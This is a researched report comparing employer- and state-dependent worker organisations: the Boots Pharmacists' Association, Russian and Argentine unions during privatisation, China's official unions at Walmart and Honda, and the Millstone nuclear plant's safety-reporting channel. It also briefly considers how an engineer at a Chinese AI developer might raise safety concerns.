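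Nearly 87 per cent of those who voted wanted to remove the BPA, but the law also required the votes for removal to equal at least 40 per cent of everyone eligible, or 2,756 people. The applicants reached 41.02 per cent, 70 votes more than they needed. If 71 of their supporters had not voted, the BPA would have stayed in place with the backing of about one voter in seven.

The Central Arbitration Committee ended the BPA's recognition on 11 June 2018. The PDAU asked Boots for recognition the same day, and Boots declined. According to the committee, the two sides then disagreed about the bargaining unit, which required another hearing in September. In 2019 the PDAU won a second ballot, this time on its own recognition.

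By then, Boots pharmacists had gone about seven years since the PDAU's first formal request without collective bargaining over pay. Nobody can know what they would have won. But the PDAU's general secretary told the committee, without challenge from Boots, that the company had cut long-serving pharmacists' premium pay for Sundays and bank holidays by 25 per cent in 2011 and that the BPA had not tried to negotiate.

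### What the certificate is worth

The BPA applied for a certificate in October 2012 and the Certification Officer refused it in May 2013, so the delay was not his fault. Chemist+Druggist's *BPA's bid for union independence thrown out over 'cosy' ties with Boots* reported his finding that Boots did not control the BPA, but that the BPA relied on the company for financial and promotional support. The refusal left the block in place because paragraph 35 protects dependent unions as well as independent ones.

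According to Bogg and Dukes, workers cannot use the procedure to remove an independent union that their employer recognised voluntarily. Had the BPA won its certificate, the six pharmacists could not have applied. The National Union of Journalists had already met this problem when an employer recognised a rival independent union with at most one member in the bargaining unit. That recognition blocked the larger NUJ and left its members no way to remove the rival. Bogg and Dukes argue that such a block must breach Article 11 even on the Court of Appeal's reasoning, because there is no way round it.

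A certificate therefore does not show that workers want a union, or that the union will stand up for them. The officer cannot consider how effective a union is, except as evidence of independence. The Central Arbitration Committee broadly accepted that the BPA was meek towards Boots, but saw this as the BPA's own choice. A union with its own money and offices could also choose to be meek and keep its certificate.

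The test is best at finding dependence that leaves a record. In the NISA case, the minutes showed that a managing director had promised a job to any general secretary of the association who later wanted to return. An official who merely hopes for a management job, or has befriended management's negotiators, leaves no such record. The officer can still take a broad view, as he did of the BPA's relationship with Boots, but in that case he also had evidence of company support.

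Refusals of a certificate of independence are rare. *Boots Pharmacists' Association (BPA)*, a page from the Pharmacists' Defence Association, the PDAU's parent organisation, counts the BPA's refusal as the first in more than twelve years and the third since 1996. A union that expects to fail has little reason to pay the fee, so the low number doesn't necessarily mean that few British unions are vulnerable to employers. The BPA, for example, had operated as a listed union without a certificate since 1979.

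Section 5 also tests only for independence from employers. A union could still pass if its leaders took instructions from a political party or steered members towards a business the leaders owned.

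## Unions and worker shareholders after privatisation: Russia and Argentina

In the 1990s the governments of Russia and Argentina sold most of their large state companies, and employees received shares in many of them. Both countries already had large unions that could have organised the new shareholders or fought the job cuts, but most Russian unions still relied on enterprise directors for their offices, their income and the benefits they distributed. Several Argentine unions acquired businesses during the sales, so their leaders had their own stake in the deals they were negotiating.

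### What the Soviet unions left behind

A union in a Soviet factory mainly administered welfare. It allocated flats and holiday resort places and paid out social insurance benefits. Nearly everyone belonged to it, including the managers. Clarke, in *The State of the Russian Unions*, traces this role to Lenin, who wanted unions to be a "transmission belt from the Communist Party to the masses". They could defend a worker against a corrupt or incompetent manager, but workers' main interest supposedly lay in higher production.

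The article draws on a longer study that Clarke wrote with Sarah Ashwin. According to *Simon Clarke*, a University of Warwick memorial page, Clarke directed research on Russian labour from 1991 until he retired in 2009, working with local teams in eight cities, including Kemerovo in the Siberian coalfields.

The Soviet unions in Russia regrouped in September 1990 as the Federation of Independent Trade Unions of Russia (FNPR). It claimed 54 million members, 72 per cent of the Russian labour force. It inherited buildings and other property, a role in running social insurance, and legal privileges, but it had almost no experience of organising workers against an employer. Clarke writes that the union apparatus mainly wanted to keep its power, privileges and property, and looked for new patrons who would let it do so.

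At the workplace, the union's patron was the director. Members paid 1 per cent of their net wages, which the employer deducted and passed to the union committee on site. The committee was supposed to send part of this to regional and national bodies, but mostly kept it. A committee at a prosperous enterprise could be rich, but it relied on the director for its rooms and on his payroll office to pass on its income. Few directors wanted to close the committee down. According to Clarke, most were happy to have it as a buffer between themselves and the workforce, doing part of management's job at the employees' expense.

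At national level, the unions depended on the government. In October 1993, when President Yeltsin was in armed conflict with parliament, the FNPR sided with parliament. The government froze the federation's bank accounts, cut off its telephones, stopped employers from deducting its dues, took away its role in social insurance and threatened to take its property. The federation survived by replacing its president with a more conciliatory one. Clarke found that union officers knew they were too dependent, but national leaders blamed enterprise unions for relying on directors, while enterprise officers blamed national leaders for relying on the state. China's official unions had a similar welfare role when the state restructured its enterprises.

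FNPR membership fell from a reported 60 million in 1993 to 29.7 million in 2005. In the Jamestown Foundation's *The Predations of the Red Directors (Part 3)*, a Russian critic described the early losses as an avalanche of people abandoning the unions, leaving a core of factory administrators and workers who served the director. Clarke agrees that the unions were close to management, but he attributes most of the decline to shrinking employment in the old enterprises, branches that dissolved because nobody would run them, and new private firms that no union tried to organise, rather than to members leaving. By 2001 only about 1 per cent of members resigned each year, and where a union existed more than 80 per cent of staff typically belonged to it. If Clarke is right, Russian workers rarely left a union just because it sided with the director. Membership cost little and came with benefits,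 so a high membership rate is poor evidence that workers trusted the union.

### The 51 per cent option

Under Russia's 1992 privatisation programme, a large state enterprise first became a joint-stock company. Its employees then chose between three ways of dividing the shares. The first gave them a quarter of the shares as free, non-voting stock and let them buy a further 10 per cent at a discount. The second let managers and workers together buy 51 per cent of the voting shares if two-thirds of employees agreed. The third, which very few enterprises used, offered a larger stake to a group that took responsibility for keeping the company solvent.

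Roughly three-quarters of enterprises chose the second option. The price was 1.7 times the book value of the company's assets. Inflation soon made this price very low, and employees could pay part of it with the privatisation vouchers that every citizen received. The state then sold many of the remaining shares at voucher auctions, which ended in mid-1994. Directors had a reason to recommend the second option, because no outsider could then buy a majority unless insiders sold. Many workers also feared that outside owners might cut jobs and close the company's housing and clinics.

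The best-known figures on the resulting ownership come from Joseph Blasi, an American specialist in employee ownership who advised the Russian government on privatisation. NCEO (1995) reports his finding that employees became majority owners of about two-thirds of state enterprises with more than 200 staff. Managers bought a disproportionate share but rarely held more than 10 per cent of a company. In June 1995 employees still held a majority in 55 to 60 per cent of companies, and in many of these, managers were buying more shares from their staff.

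Blasi later published the research with Maya Kroumova and Douglas Kruse in the book *Kremlin Capitalism*. According to NCEO's *New Book on Employee Ownership in Russia* (1996), the book draws on years of fieldwork and hundreds of interviews with company managers across the country. Managers were well placed to know who held the shares, but they may have understated their own holdings, especially shares held in the names of relatives or friendly firms. Blasi was also assessing a programme he had helped to design. Even if managers held only a tenth of the shares, they could control far more of the votes.

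Employees owned their shares individually and could sell them, so the 51 per cent was never a single block. A worker whose wages were months late had good reason to sell, and the director was often the nearest buyer. Workers who kept their shares could vote at the shareholders' meeting or sign a proxy, a form that lets somebody else vote for them. Managers ran the meeting and asked their own employees for proxies. Ten years after the sales, *Employee Ownership and Corporate Governance in Post-Privatization Russia* concluded that Russian employees had obeyed their directors, unlike employees in many other countries leaving communism.

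### How a director with 5 per cent can win

A hypothetical company has 5,000 workers. Managers hold 5 per cent of the votes and workers hold 46 per cent, which gives insiders 51 per cent in total. Outside investors bought 29 per cent at auction, and the state still holds 20 per cent but does not vote. Some shareholders want to replace the director. Half of the workers sign proxies for the director, a fifth come to the meeting and vote against, and the rest stay at home. Outside investors also vote half of their shares against the director.

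| Holder | Share of all votes (%) | Cast for the director | Cast against |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Managers | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Workers | 46 | 23 | 9.2 |
| Outside investors | 29 | 0 | 14.5 |
| State | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 28 | 23.7 |

The director wins with 54 per cent of the votes cast, although the managers own only a twentieth of the company.

A single worker would rarely gain enough to justify trying to change this. If 5,000 workers hold 46 per cent of the company in equal parts, each owns 0.0092 per cent. If a better director made the company worth $1 million more, each worker's part of the gain would be $92. The worker who tried would have to persuade thousands of colleagues, and she alone would risk losing her job and perhaps a flat that came with it. The same reasoning applies to any widely spread staff holding, including employees' shares in OpenAI.

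Workers' votes would count for much more if a union collected their proxies. With 23 per cent from proxies and 9.2 per cent from workers at the meeting, the union in the example could outvote the managers and outside investors combined. Russian unions had an office and a membership list at every large enterprise, which could have helped them collect proxies. But their officers usually belonged to the management structure, so workers had nobody independent to give their proxies to.

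### The independent miners

The coal miners had shown that workers could organise without the official unions. In July 1989 miners went on strike across the Soviet coalfields, and the official unions ended up opposing their own members. The miners elected strike committees to bypass the official unions, and after another large strike in 1991 those committees became the basis of the Independent Miners' Union. No director had founded the union, and its members were hard to replace because a mine cannot run without skilled underground workers. Pilots, air traffic controllers and dockers, who were in a similarly strong position, formed their own unions around the same time.

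The miners' union did not stay independent of management for long. Where it set up local branches, they too usually became attached to the mine's management, and Rosugol, the body that managed the coal industry, provided its national offices. Its branches, like the official union's, kept most of the dues, and they spent them mainly on welfare benefits. Clarke adds that corruption scandals and personal feuds weakened the new unions generally, and that their membership and finances were unstable.

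The miners continued to strike. Official statistics recorded strikes at 17,007 Russian enterprises and institutions in 1997, involving 887,300 workers. In the mid-1990s most of the strikers were teachers, health workers and miners who had not received their wages. But according to Clarke, employers often tacitly supported these strikes, hoping they would bring more money from the government. A mine director and the miners could want the same subsidy, so a strike over unpaid wages is weak evidence that a union was independent of the director.

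The labour code of 2001 disadvantaged the smaller unions by giving bargaining rights to the union that represented most of an enterprise's workforce, usually the FNPR's, and by ending the right of a single occupation to make its own agreement. The final draft also kept most of the government's proposals to weaken workers' protections, including wider use of fixed-term contracts. The FNPR endorsed the code, which the rival unions denounced. The FNPR had lobbied against harsher proposals and could fairly claim to have softened the code, but it also accepted losses for workers in a law that protected its own position against competing unions.

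### Argentina's employee shares

Argentina's unions had much more political influence than Russia's. Most were allied with the Peronist party, which had given workers better wages and social insurance in the 1940s. Carlos Menem won the presidency for the party in 1989 on a promise of higher pay, then cut spending and began selling state companies. That year's State Reform Law (Law 23,696) included an employee share programme for companies that the government sold.

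Employees at such a company could acquire a minority of its shares, typically up to 10 per cent, and pay for them out of dividends over several years. Until they had finished paying, they had to vote as a block, as the majority of them decided. In the hypothetical Russian company, the director won because the workers' votes were scattered. Block voting avoids that, but it gives considerable power to whoever manages the block. A 10 per cent block could not outvote a private majority owner, but it could secure a board seat and regular information.

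At the telephone company, the union managed the employees' block of shares. *From Populism to Neoliberalism* (Murillo 2000) lists "the administration and representation of employee-owned stock" among the concessions the telephone workers' union obtained. The union therefore represented its members both as employees and as shareholders, and these roles can conflict, for instance when a job cut would raise the share price.

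The programme had a further weakness at YPF, the state oil company, which the government floated on the stock market in 1993. El Cronista's *La viabilidad de la participacion en ganancias en los convenios colectivos* explains that a 1990 decree, later confirmed by Law 24,145, gave YPF's workers preference in acquiring shares. The shares were supposed to give workers a part in the privatisation, but the company cut its workforce from around 50,000 to below 10,000 in the early 1990s. Many workers who had been entitled to shares lost their jobs before they received any, and they went to court. After they had waited about a decade, a bill from Fayad, De Bariazarra and colleagues (2001), *Creacion del Programa de Propiedad Participada de los ex agentes*, which became Law 25,471, offered them compensation and suspended their lawsuits.

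### Unions that went into business

SUPE, the union of state oil workers, represented YPF's staff. Its leaders belonged to the governing party, were close to Menem and faced no organised rivals inside the union. According to Murillo, the government subsidised SUPE's purchase of the company's oil fleet and gave contracts to union companies that employed laid-off workers. It also gave SUPE the sole right to represent YPF staff after the sale, although a separate union already existed for workers at private oil companies. SUPE's strikes fell from an average of 4.6 a year in 1984–88 to 1.5 in 1990–91 and 0.5 in 1992–93.

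Murillo interviewed union leaders, ministers and managers, and recorded what each union obtained. She mainly wants to know whether a union won any concessions, so she counts gains for members and gains for the union itself together. The table below separates the two for three industries.

| Industry | Strikes a year | Gains mainly for employees | Gains mainly for the union or its leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
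| Oil (YPF) | 4.6 in 1984–88; 0.5 in 1992–93 | Voluntary retirement packages | Money to buy parts of the company; start-up contracts; sole right of representation |
| Telephones | 4.5 under the previous government; 9 in 1990; 1 from 1991 | Shares; voluntary retirement packages | Administration of the shares; executive posts for allied leaders |
| Electricity | Under 3 in 1984–88; 11 in 1992; none by the national federation after that | Shares; voluntary retirement packages | Contracts for union companies; money to buy utilities and coal mines |

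The division is rough, since a union company that hires laid-off workers benefits them as well as the union, at least while the company lasts. All three unions also received subsidies for their health funds, which union officers ran but members used. The executive posts at the telephone company less clearly benefited members.

The electricity federation went furthest. It expelled local branches that had joined a rival confederation, and stopped striking. It then took part in buying power companies and a transmission company, won the concession for a coal mine, and gained a role in the body that set the wholesale price of electricity. Such a union is an employer and earns more when electricity prices rise. If its members at a power plant it partly owns want a pay rise that would reduce the plant's profits, the union represents them but would lose money if they got it.

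Unions also entered the pension business. When Menem's government wanted to replace the state pension system with private accounts, the main union confederation, the CGT, negotiated over the plan. Araya, Barría and Drouillas rank the resulting system among the least privatised in Latin America and attribute this to the CGT's political strength. This was a gain for workers who distrusted private funds, but unions also won the right to set up their own pension funds and compete for workers' savings. They had abandoned most of these funds by 2000.

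Etchemendy's *Constructing Reform Coalitions* (2001) describes such arrangements as a deliberate way to build support for the reforms. The government offered business groups and unions protected profits in the new markets and gained allies in return. *Represión, exclusión e inclusión* (Etchemendy 2004) reports that union representatives in the Peronist bloc in Congress voted for every bill in the economic programme, and that unionists ran the labour ministry for Menem's first two years. The government changed the YPF bill to meet several of the unions' demands.

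In Russia, a union officer who defied the director could lose the committee's rooms, its income and the benefits that made people join. SUPE's leaders had less to fear from YPF's managers, but they would have given up an oil fleet by blocking the sale. Giving Russian unions their own offices and a way to collect dues without the employer would have removed much of the pressure on them, but similar measures would have done little at SUPE because the union stood to make money from the sale. SUPE's members needed to know what the union was buying and to be able to vote out leaders who put its businesses first.

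After the sale, the two problems could also combine. A union company whose main customer is YPF needs YPF to renew its contracts, so the union again depends on the employer's managers, this time as a supplier.

### Was cooperation the best they could do?

The leaders had a serious defence, because a strike is a weaker threat when many people need work and the government already wants a smaller workforce. The Spanish edition of Murillo's article, *Del populismo al neoliberalismo*, reports that unemployment in Argentina rose from 6.5 per cent in 1988 to 18.6 per cent in 1995, and that hyperinflation cut real wages in manufacturing by 36.3 per cent between January 1989 and March 1991. A leader who expected to lose could reasonably ask for retirement money and work for departing employees.

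Argentina's teachers are the best evidence for this view. They struck 44 times a year on average between 1989 and 1994, and accounted for more than a third of all Argentine strikes in 1991 and 1992. The government still transferred their schools to the provinces and gave them no concessions. Murillo's explanation is that the teachers were divided among competing unions with different party loyalties, so no single leader could offer the government an end to the strikes in return for a concession.

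The telephone workers' experience, however, shows that unions did not always have to show restraint to win compensation. A faction that opposed privatisation won control of the telephone union's Buenos Aires branch, the largest in the country, and the union doubled its strikes to nine in 1990. It could not stop the sale, but it obtained retirement packages, employee shares and money for its health fund. SUPE, the oil workers' union, hardly struck and obtained a similar retirement offer. The two industries differ too much for this comparison to prove that SUPE's members would have gained from a fight.

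Murillo attributes the difference to whether union leaders had rivals. A leader from the governing party prefers to cooperate with it, but becomes more militant if activists from another party could replace him. She tested this on 18 unions and confederations in Argentina, Mexico and Venezuela, each observed twice, and her theory fitted 32 of the 36 observations. The result may partly reflect workers' anger, which could produce both strikes and challengers. Still, at the Venezuelan telephone, electricity and oil companies, union leaders from the same party cooperated at first and became militant once opponents began to gain ground in the unions. Some of them could probably have resisted more than they did.

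SUPE's members had no such contest to use. *La lucha de los petroleros contra la privatización de YPF* quotes a defence of the job cuts as painful but unavoidable, and as achieved without strikes or confrontation with the union. It also cites studies of oil workers' resistance in towns such as Mosconi, Tartagal and Comodoro Rivadavia. Some workers evidently wanted to fight when their national union did not, so low strike figures are better evidence of the SUPE leadership's position than of what oil workers wanted.

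Cooperation also harmed people outside the unions. Etchemendy compares Argentina with Spain under a Socialist government and Chile under the Pinochet dictatorship. Argentina's unions largely protected labour law for people in formal jobs, but Argentina did the least of the three countries for the unemployed and the poor. He argues that Chile and Spain had to use relief programmes to keep social peace because they had no union allies to restrain protest, whereas Argentine union leaders could also obtain resources that might otherwise have gone to the jobless. Three countries are weak evidence for a general rule. But many of Argentina's unemployed had recently been union members, and any retirement package they had received was little help after the money ran out.

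Russia's unions can make a similar defence. *Employee Ownership and Corporate Governance* finds that Russian employees were better protected from unemployment than workers in other countries leaving communism, and directors who kept surplus workers on were doing what many of those workers wanted. The protection came with very low pay, which often arrived late. Crowley (2000) puts average labour costs in Russia at 56 cents an hour in March 1999, including benefits, less than half the level in Guatemala. He calls the FNPR largely impotent against wage delays. Its leaders were right that a call to strike might fail and reveal their weakness, since few workers answered the calls they made. But workers had little reason to risk their jobs for a workplace union that had sided with the director for years.

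SUPE's bargain did not preserve the union's strength either. Muñiz Terra's *La erosión del poder sindical en un escenario de privatización*, which is based partly on interviews, describes SUPE as losing power during privatisation. The union had kept its sole right to represent YPF's employees, but most of the people it used to represent no longer worked there.

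## China's official unions

The All-China Federation of Trade Unions (ACFTU) has the sole right to represent China's workforce. It has about 300 million members and works under the leadership of the Communist Party. Managers often chair its branches inside companies.

### Structure and money

China's current Trade Union Law took effect in January 2022, according to NPC Observer's *Trade Unions Law of the People's Republic of China*. Under Article 2, workers form unions "of their own free will under the leadership of the Communist Party of China", in the translation published as China Daily's *Trade Union Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021). An enterprise with 25 or more union members must have a union committee. The union at the next level up must approve each new branch and then leads it. The All-China Federation of Trade Unions (ACFTU) is the only national federation, and workers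 have no lawful way to found a rival.

Employers pay the union 2 per cent of their total payroll. Under CBL Translations' version of the *Labor Union Act of the People's Republic of China*, a union can ask a court for a payment order if the employer refuses. This money gives employers less leverage than the trust fund that News International gave its staff association, because a statute fixes the amount and managers cannot lawfully cut it. But the employer also pays the wages of full-time union officers and provides their offices.

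The law gives those officers some protection. An employer cannot transfer a branch chair mid-term unless the branch committee and the higher union agree, and only a vote of the members or their delegates can remove a chair from the post. Other articles limit how the union may use this protection. China Daily's text requires a union to put workers' demands to the employer during a stoppage, but also to help restore normal production "as soon as possible". The union must also support management's lawful right to run the business.

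Close relatives of a company's leaders may not stand for the union branch committee, but the law does not exclude managers themselves. Anita Chan wrote in *Organizing Wal-Mart* (2006) that to set up a branch at a foreign-owned company, the district union usually asked management for permission, and the two then picked a middle manager as chair without an election. Sometimes nobody told the employees. Yao and Zhong also write in *Unions and Workers Welfare in Chinese Firms* (2015) that managers often head company unions. According to *Union elections*, a page from the International Trade Union Confederation, the chair is typically the deputy secretary of the company's Party branch, and managers fill the other seats.

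China Labour Bulletin, a Hong Kong labour-rights group, published a 2013 student survey of factories. At Epson Engineering, 16 of the 18 union officials were section chiefs or department heads, and at Meigao Plastic all but one held management posts. Only 15.2 per cent of workers in the survey realised they were union members. Two factories cannot show how common it is across China for managers to hold union posts, but the survey fits more general descriptions of the official unions.

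### Walmart

Walmart had about 60 stores in China in 2006 and refused to let the federation into them. The federation's officials had tried asking for permission, visiting one Nanjing store 26 times in two years without getting a meeting with its manager. Walmart pointed out that union membership was voluntary under Chinese law and that none of its employees had applied.

That March, top Party leaders ordered the creation of unions and Party organisations in foreign companies to counter social unrest, according to *ACFTU Presses Foreign Companies to Accept Union Branches* by the CECC, a US congressional commission on China. The federation's local officials then took the unfamiliar step of approaching Walmart's employees directly, after work and away from the stores.

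The first branch was at Walmart's Jinjiang store in Quanzhou. Ke Yulong, a 29-year-old in the meat-packing department, had gone to the local union with two colleagues to ask how to start a branch. On the night of 28 July, about thirty employees met at the district union's office from 11 p.m. to 3 a.m., the only hours when both shifts could come. They elected a committee of seven with Ke as chair, and Walmart learned of it the next day. China Labour Bulletin's *Action Update No. 3* (2006) counted 17 branches by 15 August.

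On 16 August Walmart and the federation signed a memorandum. Walmart accepted unions in its stores, with contested elections and a ban on senior managers joining. In return, middle managers could hold up to a fifth of the seats on the committees that prepared each new branch, and the branches would support management's lawful rights. Founding meetings, previously held at night in the union's offices, moved to the stores during working hours.

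Two years later, *Wal-Mart Workers in China* (Chan, 2008) reported on six union branches in Shenzhen and Beijing. One had tried to recruit members and win higher pay, while the other five were inactive or largely under management's control. At one store, interviewees who thought they belonged to the union did not know who chaired it.

The exception that attracted the most attention was in Nanchang, where workers had founded their branch in secret in 2006 and elected Gao Haitao, who had taught himself law, as chair. He successfully fought two dismissals, and membership rose from very few to 500. The city federation repeatedly sided with Walmart, so Gao appealed to the ACFTU in Beijing, which overruled it. But in 2008, when Walmart and the federation were signing collective contracts across the country, Gao tried to get better terms for his store and the ACFTU did not step in. He resigned that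 September, and the union chair of another Walmart store in the city signed the contract for Gao's members.

Chan noticed that every branch known to have fought Walmart came from the first group, which had been organised secretly. She knew of only a few, mostly through workers' blogs, and the stores that organised first may have had bolder employees. Still, unlike members signed up by the human resources department, these workers had chosen their own officers and taken a risk to do so.

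### Honda's Nanhai plant

On 17 May 2010, workers went on strike at a Honda gearbox factory in the Nanhai district of Foshan, Guangdong. Lau's *Restructuring of the Honda Auto Parts Union in Guongdong, China* traces the strike to a rise in the local minimum wage. The company had tried to comply by moving money from workers' allowances into their basic pay, which left their total pay unchanged. According to Chan and Hui's *The Nanhai Honda Strike*, about 1,800 workers took part, and most of the workforce were student interns. The strikers wanted 800 yuan more a month and a union that represented them. The existing union president, Wu Youhe, chaired pay talks during the strike and kept walking over to the general manager to hear what he wanted.

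On 31 May about 200 people in yellow caps, carrying union membership cards, entered the factory to get the last forty or so strikers back to work. A fight broke out and several strikers were hurt. Lau writes that the township union had hired the group, and Chan and Hui's sources identified its members as locals from other villages. The district and town federations apologised to the whole workforce the next day. The strikers had begun calling for a new union some days before the fight, and on 3 June their representatives repeated the demand in an open letter.

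The settlement raised regular workers' monthly pay from 1,544 to 2,044 yuan and interns' pay by about 70 per cent. The company refused to discuss the union, saying it could not intervene in a workers' association. Employers should keep out of union elections, but here the company's refusal protected a union president whom the workers called "the boss's man".

The provincial federation took charge of the reform. In the autumn of 2010 workers voted only on additional committee seats, and Wu served out his term. For the full election in November 2011, the outgoing committee drew up a list of candidates, which the company's Party branch and the town federation had to approve. Sixteen people stood for fifteen seats. The new committee chose Liao Songshan, the deputy head of the business department, as president. All five people in his electorate became delegates to the union's congress, while the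 335 workers in the aluminium section had 23 delegates.

Bargaining changed more than the leadership did. From 2011 the union negotiated pay with the company every year. In the first round it asked for 880 yuan, the company offered 531, and they settled on 611 after a provincial union leader urged both sides to compromise. In 2013 the union accepted raises of 10.2 per cent for junior workers and 19.8 per cent for senior staff. According to China Labour Bulletin's *Five years on, Nanhai Honda workers want more from their trade union* (2015), about a hundred young assembly workers then struck for a day and got 14.4 per cent and a housing subsidy. They won the larger raise even though the union had opposed the strike. One of them said he had not had a promotion or pay rise since.

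### The closure at Changde

On 5 March 2014 Walmart announced that it would close its store in Changde, in Hunan province, two weeks later. The store's union chair, Huang Xingguo, looked like a typical chair controlled by management. He was the store's administrative manager, and his superiors had allowed an open election the year before, which he won unanimously. In annual pay talks he had usually asked for modest increases because the store was losing money.

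Huang argued that the law required 30 days' notice for such a layoff and that Walmart therefore owed its staff double the standard severance pay. China Labour Bulletin's *Taking a stand* (2014) describes the campaign, based on an interview with him. The workers signed a joint power of attorney so that the company could not negotiate with them one at a time. They voted on a list of 15 demands and guarded the store's stock in shifts, day and night. Walmart accepted nearly all the demands, but not double severance. Huang turned down its offer of an attractive job at another store.

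The city federation told Huang it supported him but asked him not to harm Changde's "investment environment" by talking to outside media. It introduced him to lawyers, who backed out once the government became involved. Officials told him the closure was lawful and that the police could arrest him at any time if he made a fuss.

He found help elsewhere, from a Guangdong law firm and from Chang Kai, a labour law professor who had also advised the Honda strikers. *Overcoming the collective action problems facing Chinese workers* compares four protests against Walmart and treats workplace representatives and outside activists as crucial to keeping such protests going.

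Sixty-nine workers took the case to the city's arbitration committee. While they waited, neighbourhood officials went door to door, warning families that the workers would struggle to find new jobs and that relatives might have difficulties too, according to China Labour Bulletin's *Arbitration committee in Changde rules against Walmart workers* (2014). In June the committee ruled that Walmart had broken no law. SHINE's *Former Wal-Mart workers sue over pay-off* reports that 63 workers settled for an extra 3,000 yuan (about $488) each and that the other six insisted on suing. The outcome of their lawsuits is unclear.

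### Independence from the employer and from the state

Walmart had little power over Huang by the end, and none over the officials who carried out Party policy by organising its staff at night in 2006. Such a union has legal powers, guaranteed money and government backing, so it can be a serious opponent for an employer while the Party wants it to be. But its members cannot make it continue when the Party's priorities change, and they cannot leave for another union. The British certificate would not reveal this weakness. At GCHQ, the government was the employer, so dependence on the employer and on the state overlapped.

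In much of China they overlap for a different reason. Local governments want companies to invest, and according to Chan, city governments control city union offices. A company can therefore influence a union officer without paying or threatening her, as long as the city's leaders want the company to stay. Chan found that local unions had for years let foreign companies refuse a union branch because local governments did not want to scare off investors. Her rule of thumb was that the federation got better at each higher level. National leaders have less reason to care about any one store, which may be why Gao could sometimes get help in Beijing.

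Higher levels of government also gave way to business. After the Honda strike, Guangdong province and the city of Shenzhen drafted rules to give workers more say in company decisions and strengthen their collective bargaining. More than forty Hong Kong business associations published petitions against the drafts, American chambers of commerce raised concerns, and the authorities suspended both. In the Financial Times' *China labour activism crossing line*, Chang Kai said the federation was "pulling in two directions", wanting both to protect workers and to support companies' development.

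### Whether the unions are reforming

Chan argued in 2006 that the federation contained officials who understood organising and were willing to push the limits. She also credited it with overcoming strong business opposition to the Labour Contract Law of 2007, which restored some job security. She thought workers wanted to take over their official branches more than they wanted a rival union. CECC's *Recent Worker Actions in China* cites various experts who said the same about the strikers of 2010, although openly supporting a rival union would have been dangerous.

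Some survey evidence is also favourable. *Worker Congresses in China* (Wang) used data on private companies from 2006 to 2014 and found that elected staff congresses improved every measure of workers' welfare except wages, with large gains where a company also had a union. *Chinese Unions and Enterprises Performance* (Fang, 2013) found that unions raised productivity but lowered profits. Lower profits may mean that workers got a larger share, but a levy of 2 per cent of payroll would also reduce profits even if the union did nothing.

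Han Dongfang, who led an independent union during the Tiananmen protests of 1989 and later founded China Labour Bulletin, long dismissed the federation as an arm of the Party. Between August 2018 and June 2019 his organisation phoned 95 local unions about 71 protests by workers. It concluded that the federation had made some effort to defend workers, but that company unions were still far removed from the people they were supposed to represent. Lau similarly thought that the union at Honda bargained because the strike was recent and the minimum wage had risen, and that nothing would oblige it to keep bargaining as long as workers could not choose its leaders.

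Chan and Hui take a view between these positions. They see real progress on pay after 2010, but also a reform of union elections that the authorities managed and then halted. The Honda record fits their account best. A later case at Walmart suggests that elections make a large difference. In 2013 the elected committee of a Shenzhen store refused to endorse a rule that let managers fire anyone who disobeyed three orders. The unions at the city's 25 other stores all approved the rule, and a committee member named Yu said management controlled those unions. China Labour Bulletin reports that Walmart sacked Yu in March 2015.

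### Chinese AI developers

None of these studies included an AI developer. This report does not cover whether companies such as DeepSeek have a union or a Party branch, or who leads it. The Trade Union Law makes no exception for AI developers, so any union branch they have must belong to the ACFTU, and a manager may lawfully chair it.

Suppose an engineer at a Chinese developer believes her company is about to release a dangerous model. The law lets a union propose remedies when it finds serious hazards to workers in the course of production, and the employer must reply, but the model may threaten only people outside the company. The chair of her union branch might also be her head of department. She could go to the district union instead, but its officials may work under a city government that has spent years trying to attract AI companies.

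## A reporting channel under outside supervision: the Millstone nuclear plant

In the early 1990s, the Millstone nuclear plant in Waterford, Connecticut, had an internal channel for safety concerns, and a federal regulator could close the plant, but neither the channel nor the regulator gave much protection to staff who reported problems. In 1996 the regulator ordered the plant's operator to hire an outside overseer for the channel before it could restart the reactors.

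### What George Galatis reported

Northeast Utilities owned Millstone's three reactors. In March 1992 one of its engineers, George Galatis, needed a replacement part for the system that cools used fuel at the Millstone 1 reactor. According to Time's *Nuclear Warriors*, he checked the safety report for how much heat the system had to handle and found the calculation missing. The plant was routinely putting 23 million BTUs of heat into a pool whose safety analysis covered only 8 million.

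The extra heat came from how the plant refuelled. The Christian Science Monitor's *Engineer Asks NRC To Close Own Nuke Plant* reports Galatis's allegation that crews moved all 580 fuel assemblies into a pool authorised for a third of that number. According to Christianity Today, they sometimes started 65 hours after shutting the reactor down, although the rules required them to wait 250. Ignoring the rules shortened the shutdown by about two weeks, and replacement power cost the company $500,000 for each day the reactor was down. Galatis wanted to tell the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors. A colleague agreed, but warned him that he would be "dog meat" if he did.

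By October 1993 Galatis was writing to the head of the company's nuclear group. A company official named DeBarba later told Time that Galatis's calculations were too conservative, that the pool had never boiled, and that the two sides had "legitimate professional differences of opinion".

In August 1995 Galatis petitioned the NRC. It replied in October that his petition was outside the relevant rules, and two weeks later it granted the licence amendment he had opposed. That December its inspector general reported that Northeast had unloaded fuel improperly for 20 years. NRC staff had known about the practice but had not realised it was a violation. Galatis kept his job, but told Time that he thought his nuclear career was over and that he would not come forward again.

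### What the NRC found

All three reactors were shut down by the end of March 1996, one for refuelling and the others because of faults in safety equipment. In June the NRC put them in a category of plants that could restart only with its commissioners' authorisation.

Meanwhile, an NRC team had reviewed ten years of staff complaints. Its findings appear in the NRC's *Order Requiring Independent, Third-Party Oversight of Northeast Nuclear Energy Company* (1996), addressed to the subsidiary that held Millstone's licences. The agency had received an average of 42 allegations a year about the plant, which the team took as a sign that the company's own channel was failing. Employees believed the company did not properly discipline managers who retaliated. The team also concluded that Millstone did not tolerate dissenting views and had repeatedly discriminated against staff who raised concerns.

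The company already knew about most of these problems. *Selected Issues Related to Recovery of Millstone Nuclear Power Station Unit 3* (Callan, 1998), an assessment by the head of the NRC's staff, lists internal or commissioned studies from 1991, 1995 and January 1996 that had found them. The January 1996 study reported that managers tended to punish people who raised safety concerns and that executives had never properly supported the concerns programme. Before the order, the programme had three or four full-time staff. A better hotline would have given executives more reports, but they had not acted on the studies they already had.

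A Connecticut state advisory council criticised both the company and the NRC for failing to respond properly to employees' concerns.

### The order of October 1996

The NRC issued its order on 24 October 1996. It set out these steps:

1. Within 60 days the company had to submit a plan for handling safety concerns and preventing retaliation, and begin to carry it out.
2. Within 30 days it had to propose an independent overseer for the NRC to approve. Nobody on the overseer's team could have worked directly on the activities it would be checking.
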